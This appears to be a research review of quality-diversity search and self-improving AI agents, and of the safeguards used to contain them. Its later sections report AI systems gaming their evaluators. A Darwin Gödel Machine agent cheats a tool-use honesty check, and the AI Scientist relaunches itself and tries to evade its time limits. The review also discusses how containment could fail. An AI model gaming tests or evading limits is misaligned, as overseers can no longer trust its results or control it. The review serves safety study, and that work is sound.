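Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, asked people about similarity instead of interest. The designer of a MAP-Elites search normally has to name the features that form the grid, which is difficult for pictures. Ding and colleagues' method therefore presents three artifacts and asks which of the last two is more like the first. A model gives each artifact a position *z* in a space with few dimensions, and adjusts the positions to reduce the error

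$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\big)$$

Here *D* is distance, *m* is a margin, and the person has judged artifact 2 to be more like artifact 1 than artifact 3 is. The error is zero when artifact 3 is at least *m* farther from artifact 1 than artifact 2 is. The dimensions of the space then become the axes of the grid. As the search finds better artifacts, the method collects new comparisons and redraws the grid.

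On a robot arm task, Ding and colleagues' method scored 72.5 on a combined measure of quality and variety. A search with the right features supplied by hand scored 74.8, and the best rival that worked out features without human feedback scored 53.0. These scores count everything each search found along the way. The collection the method had kept by the end scored only 56.4, so it explored almost as well as the search with hand-supplied features but was worse at keeping what it found.

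They also used the method to vary the output of an image generator. Raters preferred the resulting sets of pictures to the generator's own best ones by 58.4 per cent to 31.9 per cent, and most found them more varied. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) presents a similar method, also combined with MAP-Elites.

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used language models for all the work. One model writes variations on a text, and another judges how good each variation is and which niche it belongs in. One experiment produced stories about a spy and a politician, with niches ranging from romance to horror and from happy endings to tragic ones. By the AI judge's scores, the method clearly beat four simpler ways of producing texts.

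Human readers noticed much less difference. Based on their ratings, the new method scored 0.772 for quality and variety, while prompting a model repeatedly with the same three examples scored 0.767. On average, they rated the texts from the repeated prompt slightly higher. The readers were the researchers and some colleagues, but they did not know which method had produced which text.

Bradley and colleagues suspected that the search had learned to exploit errors in its AI judge. Human and AI ratings mostly agreed, but they agreed less on texts that the judge had scored between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues linked this to the risks that Ecoffet and colleagues had described. The pattern is to be expected, because a search that keeps only the top-scoring text in each niche will also keep the texts that the judge has most overrated. Zhang and colleagues expected any model of interestingness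 to develop such faults once a search optimised against it, and proposed correcting the model with new human judgements as often as necessary.

### What the guidance was for

None of these four projects measured safety. The researchers counted tasks learned and niches filled, and asked people which results they liked. Zhang and colleagues had removed the enemies and the need for food from Crafter, so their agent faced little danger. *OMNI* and *OMNI-EPIC* mention the dangers of advanced AI in their introductions. Ding and colleagues wrote that their work had many possible consequences for society, but that they didn't feel they had to highlight any of them.

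Guidance became scalable mainly because automated judges replaced people. In Ding and colleagues' work, a formula replaced the human judge in the robot experiments, and a model trained on earlier human judgements did so in the image experiments. OMNI used a language model throughout. This approach works well for taste, which people have written about at length, but less well for noticing a problem agent and intervening, one of the jobs that Ecoffet and colleagues had wanted people to do.

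A designer could easily ask the same language models which candidates are dangerous, but a method that works for boring tasks may be much too weak for dangerous ones. Suppose that half of all candidates are dangerous and that the system gives them a thousandth of the weight of the others. About one trial in 1,000 will still be dangerous, or 100 in a run of 100,000. An agent that wastes 100 trials on dull tasks loses almost nothing, but a single trial of a dangerous virus could be a catastrophe. People also find many dangerous things fascinating, so a good imitation of human curiosity may lead a search towards them.

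### Discovery with forbidden areas

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for selective discovery based on a 2015 experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune. In that experiment, MAP-Elites evolves pictures, and each niche is a kind of object that an image-recognition network can name. The benchmark would give the search program a list of wanted niches and a list of forbidden ones. The program would have to produce high-scoring pictures for all the wanted niches without ever producing one for a forbidden niche. A tester might ask for convincing lighthouses and bananas but no convincing rifles. Because a picture of a rifle is harmless, researchers could count failures safely.

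Ecoffet and colleagues also described a simpler version for novelty search, in which the program must find as many different robot controllers as it can without ever running one that hits a wall. In both cases they asked whether avoidance is possible and what it takes to reach a given level of confidence in it.

The program steers the search mainly by choosing which parents to copy. Suppose a grid of ten by ten niches has one forbidden niche near the middle, and an altered copy always lands next to its parent. The program can avoid the forbidden niche by never breeding from the eight niches around it. Copies of parents farther out can still land in those eight, so the program reaches all 99 permitted niches without entering the forbidden one. But if one copy in 100 lands in a random niche instead, the program will hit the forbidden niche about ten times in 100,000 trials, whichever parents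 it chooses.

Real searches do make such jumps, like the single mutations that produced EQU in Avida.

Near misses can help steer the search away from bad discoveries. In the picture benchmark, the program receives a score for how strongly each picture resembles a rifle, and it can abandon a line of pictures when that score starts to rise. A robot's closest approach to a wall would give a similar warning. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggested using the meanings of the niches, since a picture that resembles a revolver is probably close to resembling a rifle.

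### Recognising a place before going there

A search can avoid a region only if the program can predict which candidates will fall in it before trying them. Both lists in the benchmark name the niches, but the names do not specify which pictures belong there, just as the rule "never hit a wall" does not specify which of a thousand untested controllers will hit one. If the program learns to predict from earlier accidents, somebody has to allow those accidents. Searching for novelty makes prediction harder still, because it favours candidates unlike those the program has learned from.

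Even an accurate predictor may not be accurate enough. Suppose that one candidate in 100 is dangerous and that a screening program catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones. Among 20,000 candidates, 200 will be dangerous, and the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

For a run to have a 95 per cent chance of including no dangerous trial, the screening program could miss at most about one dangerous candidate in 3,900. A designer could make the program stricter, but it would then reject more harmless candidates.

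Prediction can also rest on closeness to behaviour that has already proved safe, and this is the idea behind much of what researchers call safe exploration. Let *h*(*x*) be the harm done by a behaviour *x* that people have already tested, and ε the most harm they will accept. If a change of distance *d* can never add more than *L* × *d* to the harm, then every behaviour *y* is acceptable as long as

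$$d(x,y) \le \frac{\epsilon - h(x)}{L}$$

If the limit is 10, the tested behaviour scores 7 and *L* is 2, the search may safely move a distance of 1.5. If the new behaviour scores 8, the next step may be no longer than 1. The search takes shorter steps as it approaches the limit, and it can explore widely without ever exceeding it.

The guarantee depends entirely on *L*. Engineers can sometimes estimate how much worse a robot's fall becomes when it walks a little faster. Nobody has a comparable figure for computer programs, where changing one character can turn a routine that copies files into one that deletes them. This kind of cautious search also cannot cross a dangerous region, so it misses any stepping stones in the safe areas beyond. Sheth and colleagues' advice to keep open-ended systems close to known safe behaviour has both problems.

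### Robots that learn varied but careful skills

The closest experiments to selective discovery come from skill discovery, a branch of reinforcement learning in which a robot learns many different ways to move without being given a task. The usual reward encourages skills that change the robot's situation as much as possible, whether or not the changes are harmful.

According to Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Kim and colleagues had introduced the problem of safety-aware skill discovery in 2022. Their method learns to predict violations of safety rules that the user has written, and uses the predictions to hold the search back. Hussonnois and colleagues objected that such rules cover only the dangers a user has thought of. They wanted a person to watch the training instead and say which of two stretches of behaviour was better. Their system adds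 the two rewards together:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{human}} + r_{\text{variety}}$$

A model trained on the person's choices supplies *r*_human, and α sets how much those choices count. A larger α gives safer but less varied skills.

The test took place in a simulated round room with four hazardous areas. After the agent had learned its skills, a second program used them to try to reach 1,000 random goals, with no information about where the hazards were. It reached 99.5 per cent of the goals using skills learned for variety alone, with an average safety cost of 12.0. It reached 98.5 per cent using the human-aligned skills, with an average of 6.7. A rival method that put human preferences first and variety second lowered the average to 3.9, but reached only 68.9 per cent of the goals.

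This gain in safety came with very little loss of ability, and is the clearest sign so far that the two need not conflict badly. But the agent still incurred more than half the original cost. The experiment also measured the finished skills, whereas selective discovery requires counting every trial along the way. The method fails that standard from the start because it first trains the agent for variety alone, with α set to zero. Hussonnois and colleagues do this because an untrained agent's movements are too limited for a person's comparisons to be informative, but it means that people learn about the hazards by watching the agent enter them.

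Most of the experiments used a formula in place of a human judge. The researchers also trained one version on 1,400 judgements they made in an hour, and got similar though noisier results. With only 40 comparisons, the skills were about as unsafe as those learned without any guidance. In a harder simulation, three of the five robots scored well on safety because they hardly learned to move under the variety reward, so a safety score means little unless one also knows how much the robot explored.

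*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) presents a method that uses preferences from many people. It learns a variety of skills from their differences and is meant to preserve the standards they share. If everyone in the crowd dislikes collisions, nobody has to write a rule against them. But a danger that nobody in the crowd recognised would not show up in their preferences.

### A search on a real robot

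Ecoffet and colleagues thought in 2020 that running an open-ended search in the real world was too expensive to be practical. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, have since run a quality-diversity search on a four-legged robot, using five hours of real movement. Their system, URSA, does much of its training in a model of the world that it learns from the robot's experience, so the physical robot needs fewer attempts.

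URSA tries to make each skill as rewarding as possible while keeping its expected safety cost at or below zero. The researchers defined the safe states by hand, and for walking, a state was safe if the robot was upright. URSA stores 4,096 examples of safe behaviour and picks new skills to try from around them. This resembles exploring within a safety margin, but the margin widens as the stored skills become more varied, whether or not the robot is getting closer to a fall.

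URSA covered four times as much variety in joint movement as two comparison methods. This variety was useful when the researchers disabled some of the robot's joints or legs. URSA then found a way to keep walking that beat all the other methods in three of five real-world cases and five of nine simulated ones.

However, its safeguard is weaker than the one in the wall benchmark. The system checks whether a state is safe only after the robot has reached it. It then leaves unsafe states out of the collection, but the robot has already been in them. The safety condition limits an expected total that the system has to estimate, so it discourages falls but doesn't rule them out. The researchers could also define safety in a few words because a fallen robot is easy to recognize, whereas people searching for new chemicals or AI agents have no such definition.

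### Putting a price on side effects

Another approach is impact regularisation, the penalty on side effects that Hughes and colleagues recommended. In its basic form, the agent receives

$$R' = R - \lambda I$$

where *R* is the ordinary reward, *I* measures how much the agent has changed its surroundings compared with some baseline, such as doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The attraction is that nobody has to list the possible kinds of damage beforehand. A cleaning robot would lose points for breaking a vase even if its designer had never thought of vases.

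An open-ended search often rewards change, so it fits badly with a general penalty on change. The variety reward in Hussonnois and colleagues' system encourages the agent to change its situation as much as it can, and the penalty would partly cancel that out. The designer is then back to listing which changes matter. Hussonnois and colleagues give the example of a robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. The glass ends up in the right place, so a penalty based only on the final state of the room would not apply.

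An agent may also accept a penalty in exchange for a larger reward. On the building site that the language model designed, a robot gains overall if a brief collision helps it bin one more brick. A higher penalty could discourage this, but if it is high enough, the robot's best plan may be to stand still. URSA's condition avoids this particular trade-off, since extra speed is not supposed to make up for a fall. However, both URSA and the human-aligned method deal with particular hazards, and neither tests a general penalty on side effects.

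### The missing benchmark

It is unclear whether anyone built the picture benchmark or the wall benchmark as Ecoffet and colleagues described them. None of the skill-discovery studies uses either. The room with four hazards comes closest to the wall benchmark, since it measures variety and harm together. To turn it into a test of selective discovery, researchers would have to count every entry into a hazard from the first trial, and report how many harmless skills the agent gave up to avoid the hazards.

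Filling the wanted niches, the other half of the picture benchmark, has become routine. In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026), coding agents write candidate models as programs, and a scheduler gives each agent a niche to aim for, starting with the empty ones. Adding a list of niches to avoid would take little work, but it would be hard to ensure that an agent asked for one kind of program never writes and runs another.

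In newer systems, the designer may also no longer control how parents are chosen. *AgentDiscover* (2026) replaces the fixed search procedure with a coding agent that can use the selection rule of MAP-Elites, combine it with others or drop it. In the 2020 benchmark, the designer's task is to find a selection rule that keeps a search out of forbidden niches. In a system like AgentDiscover, such a rule would protect people only if the designer enforced it where the agent could not change it.

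## Can anyone predict or understand what such a system will produce?

A designer has to know roughly what a search will produce to steer it away from dangerous artifacts. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested studying this problem in small, harmless systems before anyone built one that might produce general AI. They proposed rerunning searches to see how much the results vary, training a program to choose incentives, automating the study of unfamiliar artifacts, and testing simulated agents in a second simulator.

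### Replaying the tape of life

In a replay experiment, the researcher saves the complete state of a search that has already run for some time and starts several copies from it. Each copy gets a different random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, so the copies undergo different mutations from then on. If they all produce similar results, the outcome was largely settled by the time the researcher saved the state. If their results diverge, the outcome depended on later chance events.

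The idea comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who in 1989 imagined rewinding life on Earth and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like humans would reappear, and regretted that nobody could run the experiment. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews dozens of laboratory studies that have since run this experiment on a small scale, mostly with microbes.

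The best-known study began in 1988 with 12 identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Over more than 65,000 generations, all 12 evolved larger cells, faster growth and much higher fitness, often through mutations in the same genes. But only one population, after more than 31,000 generations, began to feed on citrate, a chemical in the growth medium that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present.

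Because the researchers had frozen samples along the way, they could restart that population from 16 points in its past. Citrate feeding evolved again only in restarts from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier mutation had made it possible more than 10,000 generations before anyone could see the result. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that even then, only a handful of citrate eaters appeared among 40 trillion cells.

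Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, and less so as their histories diverge. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, likewise finds some predictability in the broad results, even though individual mutations are unpredictable. This helps a designer who wants to know what will usually happen, but someone worried about safety cares more about the one population in 12, and a few replays provide little evidence about rare events. If 12 copies are all harmless, the true rate of harmful outcomes could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless copies.

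### Replays inside a computer

In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) evolved small programs that had to label a number as small, large or neither. Only three of 1,000 populations produced a perfect program. In more than half, the best program stalled at 75 per cent of the training cases.

They then restarted each of the three successful populations 100 times from every generation before the solution appeared, nearly 37,000 further runs in all. In one population, the best score had been stuck at 75 per cent since generation 28. Restarts from generation 38 succeeded about 1 per cent of the time, and restarts from generation 39 about 40 per cent. Between those two generations, the best score did not change and the dominant line of descent did not mutate. Clune had expected to see signs of progress before any sudden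 jump in ability, but the best score in this population gave no sign that success had become much more likely.

Ferguson and Lalejini point out that replays cannot guide a search while it runs, because they take longer than letting the search finish. The delay might be acceptable for safety testing, since people could pause a system and run copies in a sealed environment. However, the copies would themselves produce any dangerous artifact, so the method can warn people before release but does not achieve selective discovery. People must also choose which outcome to count, so the method cannot count dangers that nobody has thought of.

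Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, compared whole runs of a search in which a language model writes the mutations. The search evolves programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer, and each new champion has to beat its predecessors. Across 96 runs from different starting programs, the champions slowly became more alike in how they fared against 317 programs written by people, but their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers pooled many runs, but it resembles the bacterial results, in which populations with similar fitness often had different mutations. It may therefore be easier to predict what an artifact can do than how it works.

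### Self-improving agents that drift apart

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of repeated runs that year, studied self-improving agents. Each agent's language model stays fixed while a search rewrites the material around it, such as prompts, notes on useful skills and stored memories. A language model proposes a change, and the system tests the altered agent on some tasks and keeps the change if the score goes up. The study covered seven such methods and 1,030 independent runs.

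Zeng and colleagues retested every intermediate version from two of the methods. Runs that started from the same version ended with a typical spread of two to five percentage points in true quality. The systems' own scores showed the agents improving by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but careful retesting showed changes ranging from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

The cause was bad selection. The pool of proposed changes contained real improvements, but a single test picked the better of two candidates only 49.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The loop therefore kept accepting changes that had scored well by luck, and the runs diverged. The bacteria were unpredictable in a different way, because their early mutations opened a path to citrate feeding, while these agents mostly accumulated noise. Measuring only the distance between copies in a replay experiment could not distinguish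 the two.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two methods that let a web-browsing agent keep notes on past tasks. The notes increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, though each estimate is rough because there were only three runs per setting. One method improved the agent by 1.5 points when the tasks ran in their default order, roughly from easy to hard, but made it 4.5 points worse when the researchers shuffled them. Some of the notes contained false lessons, such as advice to use a programming interface when the agent could only use a browser.

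Even an exact copy of a system may behave differently from the original. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) describes two runs with identical instructions and the same recorded seed. One won all six comparisons with a reference agent, while the other got stuck checking the same log file and lost all six. This is only one pair of runs, but it suggests that such agents may be harder to replay than Ferguson and Lalejini's programs, which the researchers could reproduce perfectly from a seed.

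Other results vary less between runs. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) reports a self-improvement method that raised an agent's score on unseen office tasks from 38 to 50, with a spread of 2 points over three seeds. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), improvements from better engineering were similar when the researchers repeated the runs, while improvements that depended on a scientific insight varied more. If this holds beyond the six benchmarks they repeated, the insight-based improvements that people most want from an open-ended search are also the hardest to predict.

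These comparisons all measure performance. A safety version would have to ask how often one copy turns out dangerous when its siblings do not.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Replays show how much a search varies when nobody interferes, but a designer also needs to know what will happen if she changes the incentives. The tame foxes and the cane toads suggested that it is safer to choose among existing animals than to predict what an intervention will do. Ecoffet and colleagues' other examples fit this pattern. People bred wolves into friendly dogs, while an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees".

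Breeders can also correct a mistake in the next generation, whereas nobody could undo the release of the toads. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe, so an agent that behaved well only during tests would still be selected.

Another proposal was to vary the conditions of a search widely and look for those that reliably change the outcome. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) did something similar in *Mutation Without Variation*. They asked a language model to mutate a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so there was no selection. They tried 50 wordings of the instruction, then repeated four of them 30 times each. The table gives the average for each wording.

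| Instruction asked for | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| a program "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

Repeats of the same wording gave similar counts, so wording is a reliable means of control. But it is hard to use without testing, because instructions that seemed to mean the same thing often had very different effects. The most predictable chains were predictable because they explored very little. Across all 50 wordings, a typical chain visited about 10 program structures, while an older method that replaces random pieces of a program visited about 143.

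### A program that chooses the incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues also proposed training a controller to find such levers by itself. People would give it an exact statement of the ideal objective. The controller would propose explicit incentives, run an open-ended search with them, measure how well the resulting agents met the objective, and adjust its proposal. If *J* is the stated objective, θ a set of incentives and *A*(θ, *s*) the agents that a search with those incentives and random seed *s* produces, the controller looks for

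$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_s\big[J(A(\theta,s))\big]$$

In the maze, *J* would be the share of robots that reach the goal. A good controller should arrive at the reward that novelty search uses.

The controller takes *J* as given, and Ecoffet and colleagues say it would not help anyone turn unstated wishes into code. Reaching the goal of a maze is easy to define, but "useful and harmless" is hard to define, and if the definition omits some kind of harm, *J* does not penalise incentives that cause it. At this level the whole system is an ordinary directed search, so it can exploit a bad score. The formula also averages over seeds, so it could favour incentives that work very well in 999 runs and disastrously in one. A designer could put a heavy penalty on disasters into *J*, but the controller would then need enough runs for them to occur.

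Each adjustment requires complete searches, and random variation means that one search per setting is not enough. Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed to compare two methods, which applies equally well to two sets of incentives. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each needs

$$N \ge 2\left(\frac{2.8}{\Delta}\right)^2(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$$

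runs, where τ² is the variance between runs and σ² the variance from noisy testing. On their hardest benchmark, a difference of 3.4 points, typical of published papers, takes about 23 runs of each method. A controller that tried 1,000 sets of incentives at that rate would need 23,000 complete searches. That is feasible for robots in a maze, but hardly for a system that takes weeks to train.

### Understanding an unfamiliar design

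When prediction fails, people can still try to understand an artifact before they use it. Common tools for neural networks trace a decision to particular neurons or show which inputs activate them, and a person then has to interpret the result. Ecoffet and colleagues note that these tools are designed for particular architectures. Someone has to know which parts of the network are the neurons and where it stores what it has learned.

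A search that invents its own architectures might produce something without recognisable neurons. It might also produce a network that keeps changing its own connections, which would soon make an accurate description out of date. The safety of a newly invented learning rule is even harder to judge, because people would need to know what kinds of agent the rule can produce, and that depends on experiences the agents have not yet had.

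Ecoffet and colleagues wanted automatic interpretability, but they considered the problem too ill-defined for a machine-learning system to take on easily. In 2023, OpenAI researchers found a workable definition for one part of it. They showed GPT-4 passages of text that activated a neuron in an older language model, GPT-2, and asked it to describe what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers scored the description by the accuracy of that prediction. They ran this on about 300,000 neurons, and just over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect. The method saves a lot of human labour, but it depends on the network having neurons that respond to readable text. For an invented architecture, somebody would first have to work out which parts to describe.

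Self-improving agents like those Zeng and colleagues studied avoid part of this difficulty, because the search changes only their written instructions, not the network. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to flag sentences in the instructions that might explain an agent's largest gains, and checked each by hand. Adding just one of these sentences to the original agent typically reproduced about 90 per cent of the gain. Usually the sentence exploited a quirk of the test, such as a grader that accepted only one format for answers. People could understand the instructions quite well, although they first had to find the sentences that mattered.

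Readable text can still mislead. Kumar and colleagues warn that the comments the language model in *Digital Red Queen* added to its Core War programs may not be accurate. Reading an agent's work also doesn't reliably show whether a change helped. When Zeng and colleagues gave language models full records of agents at work, the models picked the better of two versions between 45 and 49 per cent of the time. Kumar and colleagues had more success with a simple statistical model that used only a program's code to predict how many human-written opponents the program could beat or tie. The model accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation. Its predictions could help people decide which programs to examine first, but they would be a poor basis for declaring a program safe.

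### Testing in a second simulator

Ecoffet and colleagues expected many near-term failures when an agent moved from a simulation into the real world. Any simulator has some errors, and an agent may come to depend on them. Studying this directly requires a robot, a simulation of it, and a physical copy of every test environment, which is a lot of work when the search keeps generating new obstacle courses.

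Ecoffet and colleagues suggested using two simulators. Researchers would run the search in a rough one and test the resulting agents in a more accurate one that stood in for reality. With POET, they could change some of the physical constants or rebuild the courses in a more realistic physics engine, then see which walkers still coped and whether a little more training rescued the others. Ecoffet and colleagues conceded that this would not fully represent the real world. It can reveal only errors that the two simulators do not share. If neither includes wet floors, a walker that slips on them will pass both tests.

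Zeng and colleagues ran much the same check on software agents. When they corrected the faulty tests and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The Core War programs that evolved against a single opponent had a similar weakness, and could beat or tie only about 28 per cent of human-written programs on average. Programs evolved against a growing list of past champions did better against opponents they had not faced before. More varied training may therefore help agents cope with a world their designers modelled imperfectly, as long as the variety includes whatever the designers got wrong.

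## Which safeguards do self-modifying AI systems use in practice?

Researchers can limit the damage a search does even when they cannot predict what it will produce. Between 2024 and 2026, Clune and colleagues built four systems that came closer than POET to an AI-generating algorithm. They described the safeguards for each one, which were mostly ordinary software security measures such as sealed environments, time limits and logs.

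### From writing agents to rewriting itself

In the earliest of these systems, described in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), one AI agent writes others. An agent here is a program that calls a language model, often many times, to solve a task. A "meta agent", which itself never changes, reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, designs an interestingly different one and writes it in Python. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive with its score. After 30 rounds, the best agent scored 79.4 on a reading test, against 65.8 for the best human-designed agent, and 53.4 per cent on a mathematics test, against 39.0. The gains on science and general questions were only three to four points.

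*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that does machine-learning research. The system proposes ideas, writes and runs experiments, and turns the results into a paper, which an automated reviewer scores. It rewrites the code for its experiments but not its own code. In one test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it turned 52 ideas about language modelling into 20 finished papers for about $250. The automated reviewer gave them an average of 4.05 out of 10.

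Yamada, Lange and colleagues submitted three papers from a later version to a workshop at a leading conference (*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026). Human reviewers gave one paper a score of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32 per cent.

The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) modifies its own code. It is named after a theoretical machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result. It starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, an agent from the system's archive examines records of its attempts at programming problems, picks a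 feature that might help, and adds it to its own code. The language model inside the agent stays the same. Over 80 rounds, the best score on the programming test SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On another programming test, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

People wrote the procedure for choosing what the Darwin Gödel Machine should improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too, so an agent can change how it improves itself as well as how it solves tasks. Some versions added a memory and a program for tracking their own performance without being asked to. On Polyglot, the new system's score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, roughly matching the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain. It also learned to design rewards for training a simulated robot, raising its score from 0.060 to 0.372, and to predict whether a conference had accepted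 a paper, raising its accuracy from 0 to 71 per cent. The starting accuracy of 0 exaggerates that last improvement, because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format.

A better sign of self-improvement came from moving these agents to a new task, grading mathematical olympiad solutions. Their improvement procedures, now held fixed, produced graders that were 63 per cent accurate within 50 rounds, while the original procedure typically produced graders that scored zero. The head start mattered less when agents could keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds. Agents from earlier runs then reached 64 per cent and fresh ones 61 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

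### What the researchers did to keep control

| System | Isolation and limits | Human role | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Design of Agentic Systems | Containers, which seal a program off from the rest of the computer | Inspected the generated code by hand | Archive of agents and scores |
| The AI Scientist (2024) | Very little isolation; time limits on experiments | Stepped in when a run got out of control | Copies of the files from each experiment |
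| Darwin Gödel Machine | Sealed environments, limited network access, strict time and resource limits | Monitored scores and code changes | Full lineage of every change |
| Hyperagents | Containers without general internet access; limits on time, memory and computation | Oversaw the experiments | Published logs of prompts, actions, code changes and failures |

The AI Scientist shows why later systems had more isolation. One run kept relaunching itself until someone stopped it manually, and another filled nearly a terabyte of storage. In some runs, the system also tried to get around the time limits on its experiments, and these attempts were visible in its code. Its developers recommended running it in containers, restricting its internet access and capping its storage.

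The human role also changed. Hu and colleagues could inspect the generated code by hand because a search ran for only 25 or 30 rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes and adds them to the archive without human approval, so its researchers supervised it by watching scores and reading code changes. In the main experiment of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the system had 100 opportunities to create a new agent in each of five runs, not counting the comparison methods. Outsiders who have time to read the published logs can check this work.

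Such reading proved useful in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which aimed to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they had not used. One agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers noticed this and traced it to a recorded change in the agent's code. The best honest agent scored 1.67 out of 2, so a search guided only by the score would have ranked the cheating agent higher. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it.

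In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues, including Clune and Lehman, gathered 26 cases of AI systems surprising the people who built or studied them, and concluded that such behaviour is common. Some of the surprises were discoveries and others were ways round a rule, and they attribute both to the same process of optimisation. Ecoffet and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, and the 2026 paper adds examples from large language models.

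Some safeguards limited how the systems' outputs were used outside the laboratory. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not use the agents they discovered for real software development. Yamada and colleagues got permission from the conference, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board to submit three AI-generated papers. They selected promising papers by hand, and the reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. The researchers had decided in advance to withdraw all three papers because they did not want to set a precedent before scientists had agreed on rules for such work. The successful paper therefore never appeared in the workshop.

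### Containment without steering

A container limits what a program can affect, but a search inside it can still write, run and build on a harmful program. None of these systems attempts selective discovery. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards an agent only if its code fails to run or it can no longer edit code. Every other agent can still be selected as a parent for new agents, even if it scores badly.

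That tolerance is deliberate. In the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent, two versions scored lower than their predecessors, but later versions surpassed those earlier scores. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed the archive from their system, so that each new agent replaced its parent, its typical score for predicting paper acceptances stayed at zero. A rule that only improved versions may have descendants would therefore have hurt performance, but nobody tested a rule against dangerous versions.

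*The AI Scientist* credits the lack of guardrails with some pleasant surprises. The developers had forgotten to create a folder for the results, and every successful run corrected the mistake. The system also drew kinds of graph that were absent from its starting code. But neither surprise required the open internet or unlimited storage, so the recommended container would probably have allowed both. Containment therefore does little to reduce novelty in this kind of research.

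Freezing parts of the system restricts novelty more than some other safeguards do. In *Hyperagents*, the agents cannot change the scoring program, the tasks, the underlying language model or the number of rounds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they fixed these parts to keep the system safe, prevent it from gaming its evaluation and make runs comparable. They also report that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds, and suspect that the fixed tasks and scoring may be one reason.

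One experiment let the system rewrite a part that was otherwise frozen, the rule for choosing which agents become parents. Starting from random choice, the system reached an average score of 0.491 across two kinds of task. It scored 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 with a rule designed by people. All these differences could be due to chance, so there is no evidence yet that freezing the rule lowered the system's performance.

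A container gives weaker protection once a system can act outside the computer. The paper "The AI Scientist" warns that a version of its system with access to a robotic biology laboratory could create dangerous viruses or poisons before anyone could intervene.

### How long can these safeguards last?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues wrote that precautions like their own may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as self-improving systems grow more capable, citing Clune's 2019 paper and the 2020 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues. They worried mainly that a system could change faster than people can inspect or understand it. They expected safety to depend increasingly on the quality of the tests, because the system optimises whatever the tests measure, including any bias or loophole in them.

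They did not say how capable a system would have to be to make a safeguard inadequate, or what to do when that happens. They wrote of balancing the benefits of such systems against the trust people are willing to place in them, rather than of absolute guarantees. That balance is hard to strike without a way to tell when the safeguards are failing.

Their plans also make the warning more important. For future work, they proposed letting such systems modify their own scoring procedures, then the environment in which they run, and eventually their hardware, which are the places where the present safeguards are. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had suggested something closer to the opposite, a part of the system that could not modify itself and could evaluate and halt the rest. They considered this worth exploring but did not build it.

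### Agents that become less safe with experience

Even if an agent cannot escape its container, the container does not stop it from becoming more dangerous. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw no malicious behaviour in their agents, but the tests that guided the search measured programming ability rather than safety. Other researchers have since measured safety directly in agents that learn from their own work.

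In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They found that agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories, and that agents which made and reused their own tools could introduce security flaws. Misevolution affected even agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time.

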